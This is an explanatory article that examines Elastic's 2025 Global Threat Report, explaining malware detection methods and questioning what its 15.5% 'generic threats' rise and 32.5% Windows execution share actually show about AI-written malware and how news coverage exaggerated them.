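# Elastic's report of a rise in AI-generated malware: what was measured and what it shows

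## What are malware, detection signatures and attack tactics?

In January 2026, news outlets reported that malware made with artificial intelligence had risen by 15.5% in a year and had reached 32.5% on Windows computers. They named hospitals, energy grids and financial institutions as the targets. Both percentages come from a report that the US software company Elastic published in October 2025. The 15.5% figure concerns malicious files, while the 32.5% figure concerns what attackers do on Windows machines.

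Elastic makes Elasticsearch, a system for searching and analysing large amounts of data, and sells security software built on it. The company calls itself "the Search AI Company" in its press release for that report (Elastic, 2025). Its research team, Elastic Security Labs, studies attacks on Elastic's customers and has published the yearly *Global Threat Report* since 2022.

### An ordinary infection

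Malware is software made to harm, spy on or take control of a computer without its owner's consent. The Australian Signals Directorate (2024), Australia's agency for signals intelligence and cyber security, published a case study that combines several real incidents and uses invented names. In it, Alice, who works from home, wants Notepad++, a free text editor for Windows. She downloads it onto her own laptop from a website she mistakes for the real one.

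Criminals lead people to such sites in several ways. One is to plant fake advertisements among the results for searches like "Notepad++ download", as Microsoft reported in May 2025 when describing Lumma, a password-stealing program. The approach is still in use. In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign that starts from counterfeit copies of software vendors' download pages.

Alice has downloaded a trojan, which is malware disguised as legitimate software. In her case the fake installer did the stealing itself. Many campaigns put a loader between the installer and the final program. A loader is a small malicious program that brings in another one and starts it. In 2023, the Elastic researchers Bitam and Desimone traced such a chain in *GHOSTPULSE haunts victims using defense evasion bag o' tricks*. The victims downloaded what looked like installers for Chrome, Edge or WebEx.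 The "Install" button seemed to work and no warning appeared, while a hidden script fetched a loader that the researchers named GHOSTPULSE. The loader then unpacked and started a final program. Bitam and Desimone found five different final programs across their samples, which shows why loaders are useful to criminals, who can change the final program without changing how they deliver it.

The malware delivered was usually an infostealer, which collects passwords, cookies and other data, often from web browsers. On Alice's laptop it took the work username and password saved in her browser and sent them to a server the criminals controlled. Cookies can be more useful to a thief than passwords because some keep a person logged in for days. A thief who copies one may get into the account without facing the second check, such as a code on a phone, that would stop someone who had only the password.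 In December 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) reported that thousands of Australians had fallen victim to such infections in recent months.

Criminals call the data from an infected computer a "log" and trade logs in bulk. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, quoted a specialist who monitors about 100 trading groups on the messaging app Telegram as saying that a subscription of US$400 a month may bring in the logs of 100,000 to 200,000 infected computers. In the Australian case, a criminal called Bob buys Alice's password from such a market. Her employer has not set up a second check, so the password is enough for Bob to log in. He moves through the company's network, copies sensitive data to extort the company, and then encrypts its databases so that nobody there can use them.

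Bob didn't write any of the software he used to get in. People who spread infostealers often haven't written them either, because developers rent them out for a monthly fee, with updates and technical support included. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that this has allowed people without much technical skill to enter the business. Criminals who couldn't program could therefore already use malware without help from AI.

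### The same infection as a file and as behaviour

A security product can catch an infection like Alice's by recognising the file or by recognising what the file does.

A signature is a pattern of text or bytes that identifies a known malicious file. Elastic uses signatures in the format of YARA, a pattern-matching tool for malware researchers. VirusTotal's *Getting started*, part of the manual for the tool's newest version, explains that each YARA rule consists of a set of patterns and a logical condition. For example, a sample rule in Portland State University's course page *YARA and YARA-X* matches a file if it begins with the two bytes that open a Windows program, is smaller than two megabytes, and contains either a web address of a certain form or a certain Windows command. A rule that accepts any one of several patterns catches more files than a rule that requires several at once, but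 it is less precise, so a match gives the analyst less information about what the file is.

Elastic sorts its YARA rules into categories and counts each match under its rule's category. One category is trojans and another is ransomware, which locks up data for money. Files that the rules recognise as harmful but fit no specific class go under "generic", the category that the 15.5% figure refers to. Elastic's *2024 Global Threat Report* (2024) acknowledges that any such sorting is "necessarily subjective" and depends on the vendor. Elastic also runs the same rules over programs already in a computer's memory, so "file count" is a slight simplification.

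Behavioural detection relies on what happens on the machine, whatever the file looks like. It can raise an alert when a program writes into another program's memory or looks up a web address with a suspicious ending. Elastic links each of its ready-made behaviour rules to a tactic in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. A tactic is the goal of an attacker's step, and a technique is the means of reaching it. The catalogue currently has fifteen tactics, ranging from gathering information about a target to destroying its data.

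Elastic's Windows figure turns on two of them:

- **Execution** means running malicious code. Alice's attempt to install the false Notepad++ is an example, because MITRE includes cases in which the attacker relies on a user to open a malicious file. Another is ClickFix, a trick in which a web page poses as an error message or a test for robots and persuades the visitor to paste a command into the computer. Elastic Security Labs (2025) followed one such page to the GHOSTPULSE loader and from there to an infostealer.
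- **Defense Evasion** means avoiding detection. An attacker who switches off the security software on a machine is doing this, and so is one who encrypts a malicious script to hide what it contains; MITRE lists both.

In April 2026, MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth, which covers hiding, and Defense Impairment, which covers breaking security tools (*Updates*, 2026). Elastic's 2025 report uses the old category because it came out before the split. Customers who write their own rules in Elastic's software can now choose only from the new tactics, according to Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, so anyone comparing a later tally with the 2025 one will first have to convert between the two schemes.

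A YARA rule matches bytes, and a tactic describes an attacker's purpose, so neither kind of detection depends on who or what wrote the malware. A loader written by hand can set off exactly the same alerts as one generated by an AI system.

Elastic tallies file matches and behaviour alerts separately and covers them in separate chapters. In the 2024 report, Windows accounted for 66.12% of malware detections and 92.73% of behaviour alerts among the same customers in the same year. A single infection can also add more to one tally than to the other. For GHOSTPULSE, Bitam and Desimone listed five behaviour rules that detect the infection and one YARA rule that detects the loader on disk. Neither tally is a count of infected computers, and a percentage from one cannot be used to continue a trend from the other.

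In Elastic's behaviour chart for 2024, the shares of the eleven tactics add up to 100%, so one tactic can gain share merely because another has lost it, with no more attacks of that kind than before. A change in share can be given in percentage points, the unit for the difference between two percentages, or in relative terms. A move from 8% to 12% is a rise of 4 points, but a relative rise of 50%. Elastic's 2024 report describes a change in the share of trojans from about 61% to 82% as a "21% increase", but this is a rise of 21 percentage points, or about a third in relative terms.

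### Where the numbers come from

Telemetry is the alerts and event records that security products send back from customers' laptops, servers and other computers, which security companies call endpoints. The 2024 report drew on billions of events from tens of thousands of organisations and other users, all of whom had chosen to share them. For the 2025 edition, Elastic analysed data from June 2024 to July 2025 and added public sources, according to its *Prepare for today's changing threat landscape* (2025).

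Although this dataset is large, it comes from Elastic's own customers. It normally excludes computers that run only a competitor's product and customers who decline to share data. Attacks that no rule detects also go uncounted because they produce no alerts.

The mix of customers also affects the results. Apple's macOS produced only 1.68% of malware detections in 2024, but Macs were also the smallest group among the machines that sent data, and Elastic declined to conclude that they were safer or less likely to be targets. Comparing the Linux figures across years requires even more caution. In Elastic's 2023 report, 92% of malware infections were on Linux machines; a year later the figure was 32.20%. Elastic explained that the earlier figure had included events only weakly linked to any particular malware, and that its team had since changed how it processed the data, so the drop does not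 mean that attackers had abandoned Linux on that scale.

Telemetry records attacks on working computers, which no laboratory test can do. But a change in its numbers from one year to the next may reflect a change in the attackers, the customers, or the vendor's own rules and methods.

### Where AI can come in

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that can write prose and code on request. Attackers can use one at different points in an attack like the one on Alice, and evidence about its use at one point does not establish how they use it at the others.

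AI-written malware is malware whose code came wholly or partly from an LLM. Once finished, it needs no connection to a model and runs on the victim's computer like code that a person wrote. Kerr (2025) wrote in *What the 2025 Elastic Global Threat Report reveals about the evolving threat landscape* that the rise in generic threats was "likely influenced" by criminals who use LLMs to produce simple loaders and tools quickly.

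Other malware calls an LLM while it is running and acts on the replies, so part of its behavior is not fixed in the file. Such a program may still be written entirely by a person. Defenders can also look for its requests to the model, which often go to a server outside the victim's network.

Finally, an AI agent can carry out the attack. An agent is an LLM with access to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. In Bob's place, an agent would log in with Alice's password, explore the company's network and look for valuable data. It might use only ordinary administration tools, so defenders could detect its behaviour but might find no malicious file. MITRE has begun to record attacks that involve AI. The October 2026 version of ATT&CK added AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government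 infrastructure, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of the AI company Anthropic used the same catalogue to sort the real attacks involving AI that they had investigated over the previous year.

"AI-enabled malware" covers both AI-written malware and malware that calls a model. Some studies also use the term for malware that only poses as an AI product, such as a trojan named after a popular chatbot. Such a trojan differs from Alice's fake installer only in its label, and it need not involve any AI.

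## What did Elastic measure, and what do 15.5% and 32.5% stand for?

Elastic published its *2025 Global Threat Report*, the fourth in a yearly series, on 8 October 2025. The full report requires registration, but the main numbers also appear in a press release, a blog post, an executive summary and a web page. These versions differ slightly, but together they show what the 32.5% stands for. The 15.5% is harder to identify because none of them includes the share of generic threats in 2025.

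### What went into the report

The data, from June 2024 to July 2025, combine customers' telemetry with public data and data that third parties volunteered. The amount of data is unclear. In the press release, Elastic (2025) refers to both "more than 1 billion data points" and "hundreds of millions of events", while on its web page for the report it refers to "billions of data points". All three could be true, since one event may contain several data points, such as a program's name, its start time and the account that started it, but Elastic defines neither term. Elastic (2023) used a similar figure for the edition of two years earlier, which it described as a summary of "more than a billion data points".

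The 15.5% and 32.5% figures are not shares of any of these totals, and Elastic's public summaries don't include the number of behaviour alerts on Windows or the number of malware detections.

It does give a number of malware samples, over 150,000. A sample is normally one distinct file, while an event is one rule match. If the same fake installer turns up on 500 laptops, that counts as one sample and 500 events. The 2024 report counted events. The 2025 summaries use both units, sometimes a few lines apart, so figures for the two years may not be comparable even when the category has the same name.

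Kerr (2025), in *What the 2025 Elastic Global Threat Report reveals*, mentions a new section on malware and attacker behaviour seen outside Elastic's telemetry. On the report's download page, Elastic (2025) presents these outside baselines as a commitment to transparency. They partly address selection bias, a standing objection to such reports that Finley (2025) calls "the elephant in the room" in *Elastic 2024 Global Threat Report*, a review of the previous edition. With an outside baseline, a reader can check whether a pattern among Elastic's customers also appears elsewhere. In the public summaries, however, Elastic does not compare either the 15.5% or the 32.5% with an outside baseline.

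Two other findings got nearly as much space in the press release. More than one in eight of the samples, or over 18,750 files, were designed to steal browser data. Kerr adds that more than 24% of the Windows samples belonged to named infostealer families. One would expect the two shares to be closer, because infostealers mostly target browsers. Part of the gap may exist because the first figure is a share of all samples and the second is a share of Windows samples only.

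Elastic also found that more than 60% of security events in cloud services fell under three tactics, which were Initial Access (getting in), Persistence (keeping that access) and Credential Access (stealing passwords and keys). In Azure, Microsoft's cloud, 54% of the anomalous signals came from the audit logs of Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service, and nearly 90% came from all Entra data together. Elastic treats cloud alerts as possible signs of an attack. It warned in 2024 that they are less reliable than alerts from endpoints, since an intruder with a valid account can look much like the account's owner.

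### The 32.5% is a share of alerts

On Windows, 32.5% of the behaviour alerts fell under Execution, the category for running code. The other 67.5% concerned avoiding detection, getting into systems, stealing credentials and so on.

In the 2024 report, about 58% of Execution alerts on Windows involved command and script interpreters, which are programs such as PowerShell that come with Windows and run typed commands or scripts. Another 24% or so involved Windows Management Instrumentation, an administration feature that attackers use to start other programs. One rule, "Suspicious PowerShell Execution", produced a fifth of the interpreter alerts, more than any other. A typical Execution alert is therefore about a tool already on the computer doing something unusual.

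An alert like that records which program started which, and with what instructions, so readers can't tell from the 32.5% whether AI wrote the code.

Elastic's own texts vary slightly on the 32.5% figure, though the differences matter little. The press release gives 32.5% in its second paragraph and 32% further down. The executive summary of Elastic (2025) gives 32.1%, up from about 16%. Kerr gives "more than 32%", and the download page rounds the figure up to a third.

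The unit being counted matters more. Elastic writes on the web page that 32% "of attacks on Windows focus on execution", but the data count alerts, not attacks. A single attack usually sets off alerts under several tactics, and may set off the same alert many times. In a Linux example from the 2024 report, malware that mines cryptocurrency often changes the firewall's rules one by one, triggering an alert each time. Malware also has to run to do anything, so the share of malware attacks that involve execution must be far above a third.

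Here are the shares for three years, with the 2023 figures from an infographic by Elastic (2023):

| Tactic | 2023 report | 2024 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 29.20% | 15.61% | 32.1% to 32.5% |
| Defense Evasion | 43.88% | 38.99% | about 23% |
| Initial Access | not given | 4.88% | about 19% |

The columns don't quite match, because the 2023 and 2024 figures cover all operating systems, while Elastic describes the 2025 figure for Execution as one for Windows. A Windows-only figure can be calculated for 2024. Windows produced 92.73% of the alerts that year, macOS 3.97% and Linux 3.30%. Execution made up 32.66% of the alerts on macOS and 14.56% of those on Linux. Of the overall 15.61%, macOS contributed about 1.3 points (3.97% of 32.66) and Linux about 0.5. That leaves 13.8 points for Windows, and dividing by its 92.73% share of alerts gives about 14.9%. The share on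 Windows therefore rose from about 14.9% to 32.5%, which is slightly more than the press release's "nearly doubled".

The rise in Execution's share doesn't show whether attackers ran malicious code more often, because the shares have to add up to 100% and one can rise just because others fall. Between the 2024 and 2025 reports, Execution gained about 17 points and Initial Access about 14, while Defense Evasion lost about 16 and the remaining tactics together lost about 15. Initial Access nearly quadrupled, a much steeper rise than Execution's, but it wasn't among the key findings for Windows. If 156 of 1,000 alerts in the earlier year had been for Execution, and the total then fell to 480 while Execution stayed at 156, its share would be 32.5%. If the total had instead doubled to 2,000, the same share would mean 650 Execution alerts, more than four times as many. Without the totals, nobody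 outside Elastic can tell which case is closer to what happened.

The 2023 column also shows that most of the rise reversed an earlier drop. Execution stood at 29.20% in 2023, roughly halved in 2024, and then doubled to about three points above its 2023 level. The 2023 figures come from an infographic, but they agree with the 2024 report, in which Elastic said that Defense Evasion, Execution and Persistence had together made up more than 81% the year before. The infographic's figures for the three add up to 81.06%. In its overview of tactics for 2024, Elastic pointed out the rise in Persistence and the fall in Defense Evasion but not the drop in Execution, writing only that it "remained prevalent".

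So most of the 2025 increase is a rebound. The figure halved between the 2023 and 2024 reports, even though LLMs were getting better and more people were using them, so it probably doesn't track the spread of AI among attackers.

In its executive summary, Elastic attributes the new ranking to a strategic shift, in which attackers run their code as soon as they get in and spend less effort on hiding. Elastic notes that this breaks a three-year trend of Defense Evasion ranking first. Defense Evasion did lose first place in 2025, after its share had fallen twice in a row. That fall looks like a more reliable finding than the doubling of Execution because it doesn't depend on one unusual year. Kerr reads the rise in Initial Access the same way, as a sign that attackers want an easy foothold from which to run other code quickly.

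This may well be right, but other changes would produce similar numbers. Kerr names ClickFix, which tricks people into pasting and running a command, as one of the most common ways of delivering trojans and infostealers. Each victim runs a suspicious command through one of Windows' own tools, which is what the Execution rules are designed to detect. More ClickFix pages would therefore raise Execution's share even if attackers' attitude to stealth hadn't changed. New or better Execution rules would also raise it, as would a change in which customers send data. Elastic said of its 2024 split between operating systems that the populations of machines "fluctuate regularly to small degrees". Small fluctuations wouldn't double a share by themselves, though changes to the rules might.

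### The 15.5% has more than one reading

The 15.5% is the rise in "generic" threats. Elastic inferred AI's part in that rise rather than measuring it. In its 2024 report, Elastic had suggested a more ordinary origin for some of these files, a beginner who had just started writing malware.

The starting point is known. Generic threats made up 8.03% of malware detections in the 2024 report, a distant second to trojans at 82.03%. From there a "rise of 15.5%" can mean two quite different things:

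- If the share rose by 15.5% of itself, it went from 8.03% to 8.03 × 1.155, or about 9.3%. That is an extra 1.2 detections in every hundred.
- If it rose by 15.5 percentage points, it went from 8.03% to about 23.5%, and generic threats nearly tripled their share.

The second change is more than twelve times the size of the first. (A chart of malware families in the 2024 report has yet another "Generic" figure, 5.01%, but the table of categories is the natural baseline for a statement about a category.)

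Elastic has tended to write changes in percentage points as plain percentages. Its "21% increase" in trojans was a rise in points. In 2024 it also wrote that a technique with nearly 47% of detections had "decreased about 35% to 12%", which is only correct in percentage points. The infographic for that edition (Elastic, 2024) has Persistence rising by 8%, when its share had gone from 7.98% to 15.28%, a relative rise of 91%. If Elastic described the 2025 figures in the same way, "15.5%" means percentage points.

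There is also the question of what filled the gap that trojans left. According to Kerr, trojanised software made up about 61% of samples in the new data, so about 21 points went to other categories. The table shows what each reading implies, on the assumption that the 61% and the 82.03% use the same base:

| Share of malware detections | 2024 | 2025, relative rise | 2025, rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
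| Trojans | 82.03% | about 61% | about 61% |
| Generic | 8.03% | about 9.3% | about 23.5% |
| Everything else | 9.94% | about 30% | about 15.5% |

On the relative reading, "everything else" has to triple without any single category in it overtaking generic threats, which rank second. Help Net Security's *Attackers don't linger, they strike and move on*, a trade-press account of the full report, gives the order as trojans, generic threats, rootkits and cryptominers. (A rootkit hides malware deep in the operating system, and a cryptominer uses the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency.) If generic threats stood at 9.3%, rootkits and cryptominers could have at most 18.5% between them, so ransomware, backdoors and the remaining small categories would need at least 11%. In 2024 those categories, with rootkits presumably included under "other", came to 5.55%. This could have happened, since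 cryptominers alone held 21.80% in 2023, but several kinds of malware would have had to grow at once, which the percentage-point reading does not require.

The assumption about the base is a weak point in this argument, because the 82.03% is a share of signature events, while Kerr's 61% is described as a share of samples. If a few trojans infected very many machines, they would account for a large share of events but very few of the samples, so the different counting methods might partly explain the 21-point gap. Elastic did attribute the high 2024 figure to a small number of trojanised applications that had spread widely.

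The wording of Elastic's web page, however, suggests a relative increase. The page shows a large "16%" followed by the words "more generic threats were detected", which would normally mean 116 detections for every 100 the year before. The press release contains a second hint, a sentence reporting that generic threats jumped 15.5% and that execution on Windows nearly doubled. If generic threats had gone from 8% to 23.5%, a press officer could have written that they nearly tripled, and very likely would have.

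The web page's "16% more" is probably weak evidence that the 15.5% is a relative rise. The same page describes alerts as "attacks", and the 2024 material contains clear errors. For example, its chart of Execution techniques on Windows repeats the Linux figures, giving 72.09% for command and script interpreters where the text beside it gives 58%. Someone who saw "15.5%" in the report could easily have written "16% more" on the web page without asking what it was a percentage of. The arithmetic of the categories suggests a rise in percentage points, although the public wording suggests a relative one. The 2025 table of malware categories, the counterpart of the one with the 8.03%, would show which is right. Until someone checks that table against the press release, anyone who quotes the 15.5% should add that its meaning is uncertain.

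Read literally, the web page could also mean that the number of generic detections, rather than their share, grew by 15.5%. In that case, the length of the period matters. A chart of credential theft in the 2024 report covers the twelve months from July 2023 to June 2024, while "June 2024 to July 2025" is fourteen months if it includes all of both June and July. At a constant monthly rate, fourteen months yield 16.7% more detections than twelve. A 15.5% rise in the raw count could therefore mean that generic threats arrived at the same rate as before, or slightly more slowly. Elastic may have adjusted for this, or its period may have been shorter than the dates suggest. New customers would also raise a raw count.

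The two readings based on shares have the same problem as the Windows figure, because a category's share can rise when another category shrinks. If 10,000 detections followed the proportions in the 2024 report, 8,203 would be trojans, 803 generic threats and 994 others. If trojans then fell to 2,811 and the other counts stayed the same, trojans would make up 61% of the new total of 4,608 and generic threats 17.4%. The generic share would have more than doubled, from 8%, with no increase in generic detections. If the 15.5% is a rise in percentage points, the fall in trojans alone could account for about 9.4 of the 15.5 points, and growth in generic threats would only have to account for the rest.

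The relative reading gives a stranger result. Generic threats made up about 45% of non-trojan detections in 2024. If they were 9.3% of all detections in 2025, they made up only about 24% of non-trojan detections that year. Their share of all detections would have risen slightly, while the combined share of rootkits, cryptominers and the other small categories would have risen much more. The growth that needed explaining would then be in those smaller categories.

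Even if 15.5% means a gain of 15.5 percentage points, it would not stand out in Elastic's figures, where swings of this size seem to be normal. The share of trojans rose 21 points in one year and apparently fell by as much the next. Cryptominers lost more than 17 points between the 2023 and 2024 reports. Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool that criminals often steal, was the most common malware family in the 2024 report, with 27.02% of infections, but was down to about 2% in the 2025 press release.

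## Does the rise in generic malware show that AI wrote it?

Elastic does not say that it traced any generic file to an LLM. It infers AI's part from the trend, and Kerr hedged the inference with the words "likely influenced by". Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. LLMs make simple loaders quick and easy to write.
2. A newly written loader belongs to no known malware family, so a signature that catches it will probably put it under "generic".
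3. Generic detections rose.
4. LLMs therefore probably contributed to the rise.

The strength of this argument depends on the claim it is used to support. Kerr's sentence says only "influenced", so it would be true if a few of the criminals behind these files had used a chatbot, and it would be surprising if none had. Elastic (2025) claims more in the German edition of its executive summary. It first calls LLM use the probable driver of the trend, then warns customers that the growth in AI-generated threats is dramatically increasing the amount and variety of malware they face. That would be true only if LLMs accounted for a large part of the rise.

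### The case for the inference

Elastic (2024) suggested that generic malware might come from "an aspiring malware developer new to the ecosystem". Beginners like this gain the most from an LLM, because it lets them produce a working program they could never have finished alone. An experienced developer who already has a working loader saves only a few hours. Elastic published this description a year before it brought AI into the explanation, so it can't have tailored the description to fit.

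The quality of the files also suggests this. Help Net Security describes the new loaders and scripts as often crude but very numerous, and says that skill and time used to limit how many of them attackers could produce. Malware written by many beginners would plausibly end up in the generic category, which covers files that don't match a known family.

Beginners could already rent finished malware, though, and many attackers still use it. Remcos, a ready-made program for controlling other people's computers, had a 9.33% share in Elastic's 2025 press release. A newcomer who buys Remcos is counted under that name and doesn't add to the generic count. LLMs would raise the generic count only through people who write their own tools.

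Elastic's 2024 report also seems to count against the inference. Elastic wrote there that the use of AI to create "more adaptive malware" had "yet to see wide adoption". This doesn't contradict the later claim, since adaptive malware is more ambitious than a simple loader and a lot can change in a year. But 8.03% of detections were already generic when Elastic saw little AI-driven malware, so something other than AI was presumably producing most of those files, and it may have gone on to produce more of them. Elastic's public summaries don't measure AI use in either year, so they don't show how much adoption changed.

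### A leftover category

Signatures don't identify who wrote a file, so the generic category doesn't show whether AI wrote the malware in it. An LLM-written loader may count as a trojan if it poses as an installer, and a human-written loader may count as generic. Not all loaders count as generic, either. GHOSTPULSE has its own rule and made up 12% of signature events in the 2025 press release.

The size of the generic category also depends on which rules analysts have written. A rule for a newly identified family can move that family's files out of the category, and another broad rule can bring in files that previously matched nothing.

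A signature rule can also only match patterns that somebody has put into it, usually after seeing them in earlier malware. If LLMs produce code that is really new, much of it will match no rule and won't appear in the tally. In the executive summary, Elastic advises relying less on static signatures because AI makes malware more varied. If Elastic is right, its signature tally probably misses a good deal of AI-written malware, and a rise in the tally is a poor guide to how much of it there is.

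### Why the generic share can mislead

The fall in trojans alone could have doubled the generic share without any extra generic files. The share can also stay flat while generic malware increases. For example, 1,000 detections might include 820 trojans, 80 generic files and 100 others. If generic detections doubled to 160 while trojans grew to 1,740, the total would be 2,000 and the generic share would still be 8%. A change in the generic share, or the lack of one, is therefore not enough to tell whether AI wrote the malware.

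Elastic attributed the 2024 peak in trojans to a few widespread applications, and added that few of the organisations sharing data restricted which unknown programs could run. Trojans may have fallen afterwards because some of those applications stopped circulating, which would have raised every other category's share.

A longer series would help, but the public figures give only a rough upper limit for 2023. Trojans made up around 61% that year and cryptominers 21.80%, so generic threats could have made up at most about 17%. If "15.5%" is a relative increase, generic threats rose from 8.03% to 9.3%, which would still be below their 2023 level if that level was, say, 12%. If it means 15.5 percentage points, they rose to about 23.5%, which is higher than any level possible in 2023.

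### What happened to the Linux figures

Linux's share of malware fell sharply after 2023, while Windows's share rose. Elastic attributed the Linux drop partly to a change in its own method. In the 2023 edition, Windows machines produced about 6% of malware signature events, according to FutureCIO's *Ransomware is expanding and diversifying, study warns* (2023). A year later they produced 66.12%, which, taken at face value, is an elevenfold increase.

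The behaviour alerts in Elastic's 2024 report support the explanation that the method had changed. Windows made up 94.2% of those alerts in one year and 92.73% in the next, while Linux went from 2.80% to 3.30%. Elastic treats these proportions as reflecting which machines send it data, so the mix of machines had stayed nearly the same while the malware figures changed drastically.

Such a change affects the categories too. Cryptominers fell from 21.80% to 4.39% between the same two editions. Many cryptominers run on Linux servers, so removing Linux events with only a weak link to any particular malware could explain part of that fall, although Elastic doesn't make the connection. Elastic used the same revised process to calculate the 8.03% for generic threats.

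For the 2024 malware figures, Elastic kept only signature events "for named malware families". It is unclear how files that fit no specific class passed this filter. Perhaps Elastic treated "Generic" as a family name, since it appears in the chart of families with 5.01%. But the filter may also have removed some generic matches. If Elastic loosened it for the 2025 edition, the generic category would have grown for that reason alone. Elastic doesn't say in its public summaries whether it kept the filter.

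### New rules find more files

The signatures also changed. abuse.ch's *MalwareBazaar Database*, a public collection of malware samples, records when each YARA rule first matched a file there. One of Elastic's generic rules for Windows first matched on 19 November 2024, in the middle of the period the 2025 report covers. Two others first matched earlier, on 21 February and 11 March 2024.

A detection rule added late in one reporting period can make malware appear to increase in the next. If the 2024 report's malware figures cover July 2023 to June 2024, as its chart of credential theft does, a rule introduced on 11 March 2024 would have been active for less than four months of that period. It would have been active for all of the 2025 report's period, which may be as long as fourteen months. Even if matching files appeared at a constant rate, the rule would have recorded more than three times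 as many detections in the second period.

Elastic may have written a rule before the date of its first match. Three rules are also a tiny part of the set. abuse.ch's *YARA Rule Repository* at one point listed 2,075 rules from Elastic, and abuse.ch later listed 3,144, an increase of about half. Both counts are more recent than Elastic's data, so they don't show how many rules Elastic added between its two reports, but they make it likely that it added some.

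### Finley's criticism, which applies to both sides

When Joshua Finley raised the problem of selection bias in his review of the 2024 edition, he was referring to a reported rise of about 31% in process injection, in which an attacker places malicious code inside another program that is already running. Process injection made up 53.39% of all Defense Evasion detections on Windows that year. Elastic had recently improved its ability to detect code in memory that corresponds to no file on disk, and had described the method in May 2023. Finley thought it "highly likely" that the rise came from this better detection, and not entirely from a change in what attackers did.

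The same thing could happen with generic threats. A vendor that gets better at writing broad signatures will find more files that it can recognise as harmful but can't name. Finley claims only that a count of detections can't separate better detection from a change in attackers' behaviour, not that their behaviour stayed the same.

In Elastic's favour, he also suspects that research under-counts the use of AI in writing malware, because its traces "are not always distinct". Every category may contain AI-written files that no one has noticed, so the lack of confirmed cases in Elastic's data is only weak evidence that there were none.

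But if Finley is right that the traces are too faint for analysts to see, Elastic can't have identified AI authorship from the files either, and its only evidence is the rise in generic threats. Finley expected better information to come from leaks, such as the internal chat logs of the ransomware group Black Basta, in which criminals may discuss the tools they use. He also doubted that malware authors gain much from AI. Most malware uses well-known methods, he argued, and so benefits less from AI than other kinds of attack do. That is plausible for professionals who already know the methods, but less convincing for the beginners in Elastic's account.

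### Is there any direct evidence of authorship?

Elastic's public texts on the 2025 report give no evidence that AI wrote the malware. The press release describes generic threats as "typically loaders built using AI", but it doesn't identify any of these loaders or explain how anyone recognised one. Elastic's *Threat research* page calls the rise "likely driven by AI" without explaining why. Kerr's post names several pieces of malware that Elastic studied closely, including the infostealers BANSHEE and EDDIESTEALER and the espionage tool FINALDRAFT, but doesn't attribute any of them to an LLM. On the download page, Elastic promises research on how AI "will impact security teams this coming year", which is a forecast. Help Net Security's account of the full report covers file types and cloud logins in detail but mentions no test of authorship.

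Elastic put AI in the headline of its press release but supported it with a trend, when the best support would have been a confirmed case of AI-generated malware. This suggests that Elastic had no such case, or none it thought worth showing, though the full report may include one.

### What data would test it

Absolute counts would help most, because readers can't tell from the published shares whether the number of generic detections grew. Assuming that "15.5%" means percentage points and that generic threats reached about 23.5% of detections, generic detections nearly quadrupled if the number of trojan detections stayed the same, but didn't grow if the total number of detections fell by about two thirds.

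It would also be useful to know how many items the percentages are based on. The press release gives shares of 12% for GHOSTPULSE, 9.33% for Remcos and 6.67% each for the infostealers Lumma and RedLine. These match 9, 7, 5 and 5 items out of 75. One would expect this pattern from a total of 75 or 150 items, not hundreds of millions of events, though it may be a coincidence, or the figures may come from a separate, smaller dataset.

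Next, Elastic would need to hold the signatures constant. It could count only matches from rules that existed throughout both periods, or run one fixed set of rules over the stored files from both years. Elastic publishes its rules, so outside researchers could run the second test on public malware collections, but only Elastic can run it on its customers' data.

Even a real increase in generic files would not show whether AI wrote them. To find out, analysts would have to draw a random sample of generic detections from each year and examine the files for signs of AI, preferably without knowing which year each came from. They should do the same for a named category, such as trojans. If signs of AI were just as common there, the generic category would have no special link to AI.

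Suppose that generic detections rose by 15.5% and that those unconnected with AI held steady. For LLMs to explain the whole rise, about 13% of the second year's generic detections (15.5 of every 115.5) would have to be ones that would not have occurred without LLMs. If generic detections nearly quadrupled, the figure would be about 75%. A random sample of 400 files has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so it could distinguish these two cases if the signs of AI are reliable. The share of AI-written files would still overstate the effect of AI, because some criminals who used it would otherwise have written or copied a loader without it.

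Existing collections of AI-linked malware can't show what proportion of ordinary generic files an LLM helped to write, because every sample in them was already linked to AI. One example is *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42. It covered 405 samples, of which only 12 had reached real endpoints, according to *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026).

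## How did the January 2026 version arise, and were hospitals, energy grids and banks the targets?

Elastic did not attribute the 32.5% to AI or name hospitals, energy grids or banks as targets in its press release, its executive summary or Kerr's post. Both claims appear in Brandsit's *AI democratises cybercrime. Windows on target for hackers*, an English article on a Polish news site. The January 2026 coverage also contains both, so it probably comes from that article or from a Polish text that the article was based on.

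### How the wording changed

The claim about AI became stronger before any journalist wrote about it. Kerr hedged it, but in the press release Elastic calls generic threats "typically loaders built using AI". The trade site KBI Media posted the Australian version on 9 October 2025, with a short summary above the release. In that summary, Elastic's figure refers only to "AI-built malicious loaders", not to generic threats. On the same day, SecurityBrief Australia's *AI-driven cyberattacks surge, targeting Australian organisations* (2025) used nearly the same phrase and named the same three Australian companies as examples. Both sites therefore probably worked from one text, most likely sent out by Elastic's local press office.

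| Text | What rose (by 15.5%) | What reached about 32.5% on Windows | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerr | Generic threats, a trend "likely influenced by" criminals who use LLMs | The tactic Execution | |
| Elastic, press release | Generic threats, "typically loaders built using AI" | Execution of malicious code | Drops "likely" |
| Elastic, Australian summary | "AI-built malicious loaders" | Execution of malicious code | Drops "generic threats"; adds Qantas, CommBank and Optus |
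| Brandsit | Malware created with the support of AI | The share of "such threats" | Widens loaders to all malware; drops "execution"; adds energy, finance and healthcare |
| January 2026 coverage | AI-made malware | AI-made malware | Turns the sectors into hospitals, energy grids and financial institutions |

Dropping the word "generic" distorted the claim more than dropping "likely". A reader who sees "generic threats" can at least ask what the category contains. "AI-built malicious loaders" sounds like a count of files that someone had examined and found to be AI-built, and Elastic has not published such a count.

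The table is ordered from the weakest wording to the strongest, which may not be the order in which people copied from one another. Brandsit, for example, may never have seen the Australian summary.

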